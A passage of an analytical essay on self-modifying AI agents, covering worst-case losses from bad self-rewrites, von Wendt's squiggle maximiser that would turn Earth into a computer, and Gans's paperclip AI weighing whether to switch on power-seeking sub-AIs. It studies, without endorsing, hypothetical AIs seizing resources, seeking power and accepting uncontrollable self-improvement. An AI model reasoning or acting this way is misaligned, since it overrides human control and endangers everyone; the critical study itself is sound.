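If one step is an hour, the factory program could accept a rewrite that stops the line for good after 688 hours. At the start, this rewrite lowers the program's discounted value by just under 0.1. The loss can come sooner with stronger discounting. If γ is 0.9 and ε is unchanged, the agent could lose all its remaining reward after 44 steps. If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing, as in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues.

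These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decline this way. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it afterwards. An agent that runs for only 100 steps is at little risk, as the table shows. One that runs for thousands of steps would need some way to catch bad rewrites later. The success-story algorithm undoes changes that are followed by poor results, which might help if it detected the damage in time and the rewrite hadn't disabled it.

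Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors. Self-modification doesn't make these agents' worst possible losses grow over time, because they accept only rewrites they consider optimal. But the losses can be large from the start. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an agent that misjudges the value of each step by 0.001 can lose at most 0.2 out of 100. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.001 at every step, the upper limit on its loss is 18, and the true worst case is at least half that. An agent whose beliefs lead it to misjudge whether its plan is working can therefore do badly even if it never makes a harmful rewrite.

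### How far a maximiser would go

A maximiser might spend most of its existence improving itself if doing so helps with almost any goal. Von Wendt defends this view in the online essay *Prediction* with the example of an AI that wants to make as many squiggles as possible. With existing technology, it could turn the Earth into squiggles. With better technology, it might do the same to most of the matter it could ever reach, so starting early would waste resources on a poor plan. The AI might also lose to a more intelligent rival. Von Wendt concludes that it would first increase its computing power and improve its code, turning the Earth's surface into a computer.

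In his account, the AI should stop improving itself only when more intelligence would make it less likely to produce the maximum number of squiggles in the time left. He thinks it could take millions or billions of years to reach that point. But an agent that maximises the expected number of squiggles should stop when further improvement would no longer raise the expected number, even if it would still increase the chance of reaching the maximum.

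Von Wendt assumes that intelligence has no absolute limit. A commenter objected that its usefulness has a limit, since no amount of intelligence will beat a human chess master after giving up a rook at the start. Von Wendt replied that more computing power can always improve performance on some tasks, such as predicting the future or calculating digits of pi. That is true, but a billion more digits of pi might not add any squiggles. His argument holds only if each further improvement adds more squiggles than the delay loses.

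He also relies on the AI never being certain that it has no rivals, but a maximiser doesn't need certainty to start production. If another century of preparation would remove a one-in-a-million chance of defeat but reduce the final number of squiggles by one part in 100,000, the AI should start production.

The argument applies to goals with no time limit, and von Wendt accepts that discounting could defeat it in some cases. He adds that the gain from using the whole reachable universe is so large that even an agent that discounts strongly should wait for a while. If waiting multiplies output by G and the agent discounts by a factor γ each year, it should wait n years only if G × γ<sup>n</sup> is greater than 1. If G is 10<sup>20</sup>, the agent should wait at most about 4,600 years at a discount rate of 1% a year. A wait of a million years requires a rate below 0.005%. An agent with no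 discounting, no deadline and gains that never run out would never start production, like the agent in Hutter's example that never collects its reward.

By contrast, the economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a paperclip maximiser might refuse some improvements because it couldn't control the result. In his model, a more powerful agent can take everything from a weaker one. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such an AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on.

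Gans's AI can still revise its plans. It switches on research AIs, which might find ways to make paperclips from new materials, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI has the same reason as Gans's AI to leave power-seeking AIs switched off. This argument assumes that research alone never gives an AI power, which is doubtful if the research produces something others could use to take resources.

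The conclusion depends on the assumption that improvement requires a separate AI with a different goal. Coding agents that edit their own harnesses don't fit this assumption well, since each new version works on the same kinds of task as the old one. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve itself as a single agent and commit its later self to its original goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem describes an agent that can do this, but only if it chooses perfectly. Tětek and colleagues' result gives an imperfect agent some reason to worry about what it will become.

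Gans also assumes that the paperclip AI would certainly lose everything. He argues that even if it gave the other AI the goal of handing over resources, the other AI could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep gaining power. This is a plausible risk, but he doesn't prove that it always happens, and a maximiser would weigh the odds. Suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips by itself, or a million if it switches on a more powerful AI that stays loyal. If a disloyal AI would leave it with no paperclips, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in 10,000.

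Von Wendt assumes that the AI will keep its goal as its intelligence grows, while Gans assumes that greater power will belong to another agent with different interests. A maximiser unsure which is right would multiply the gain from an improvement by the chance of keeping control, then compare the result with what it could get by staying as it is. After its plan has failed, staying as it is may yield nothing, so it would have reason to accept improvements it would have refused while the plan was working, including some it had little chance of controlling.
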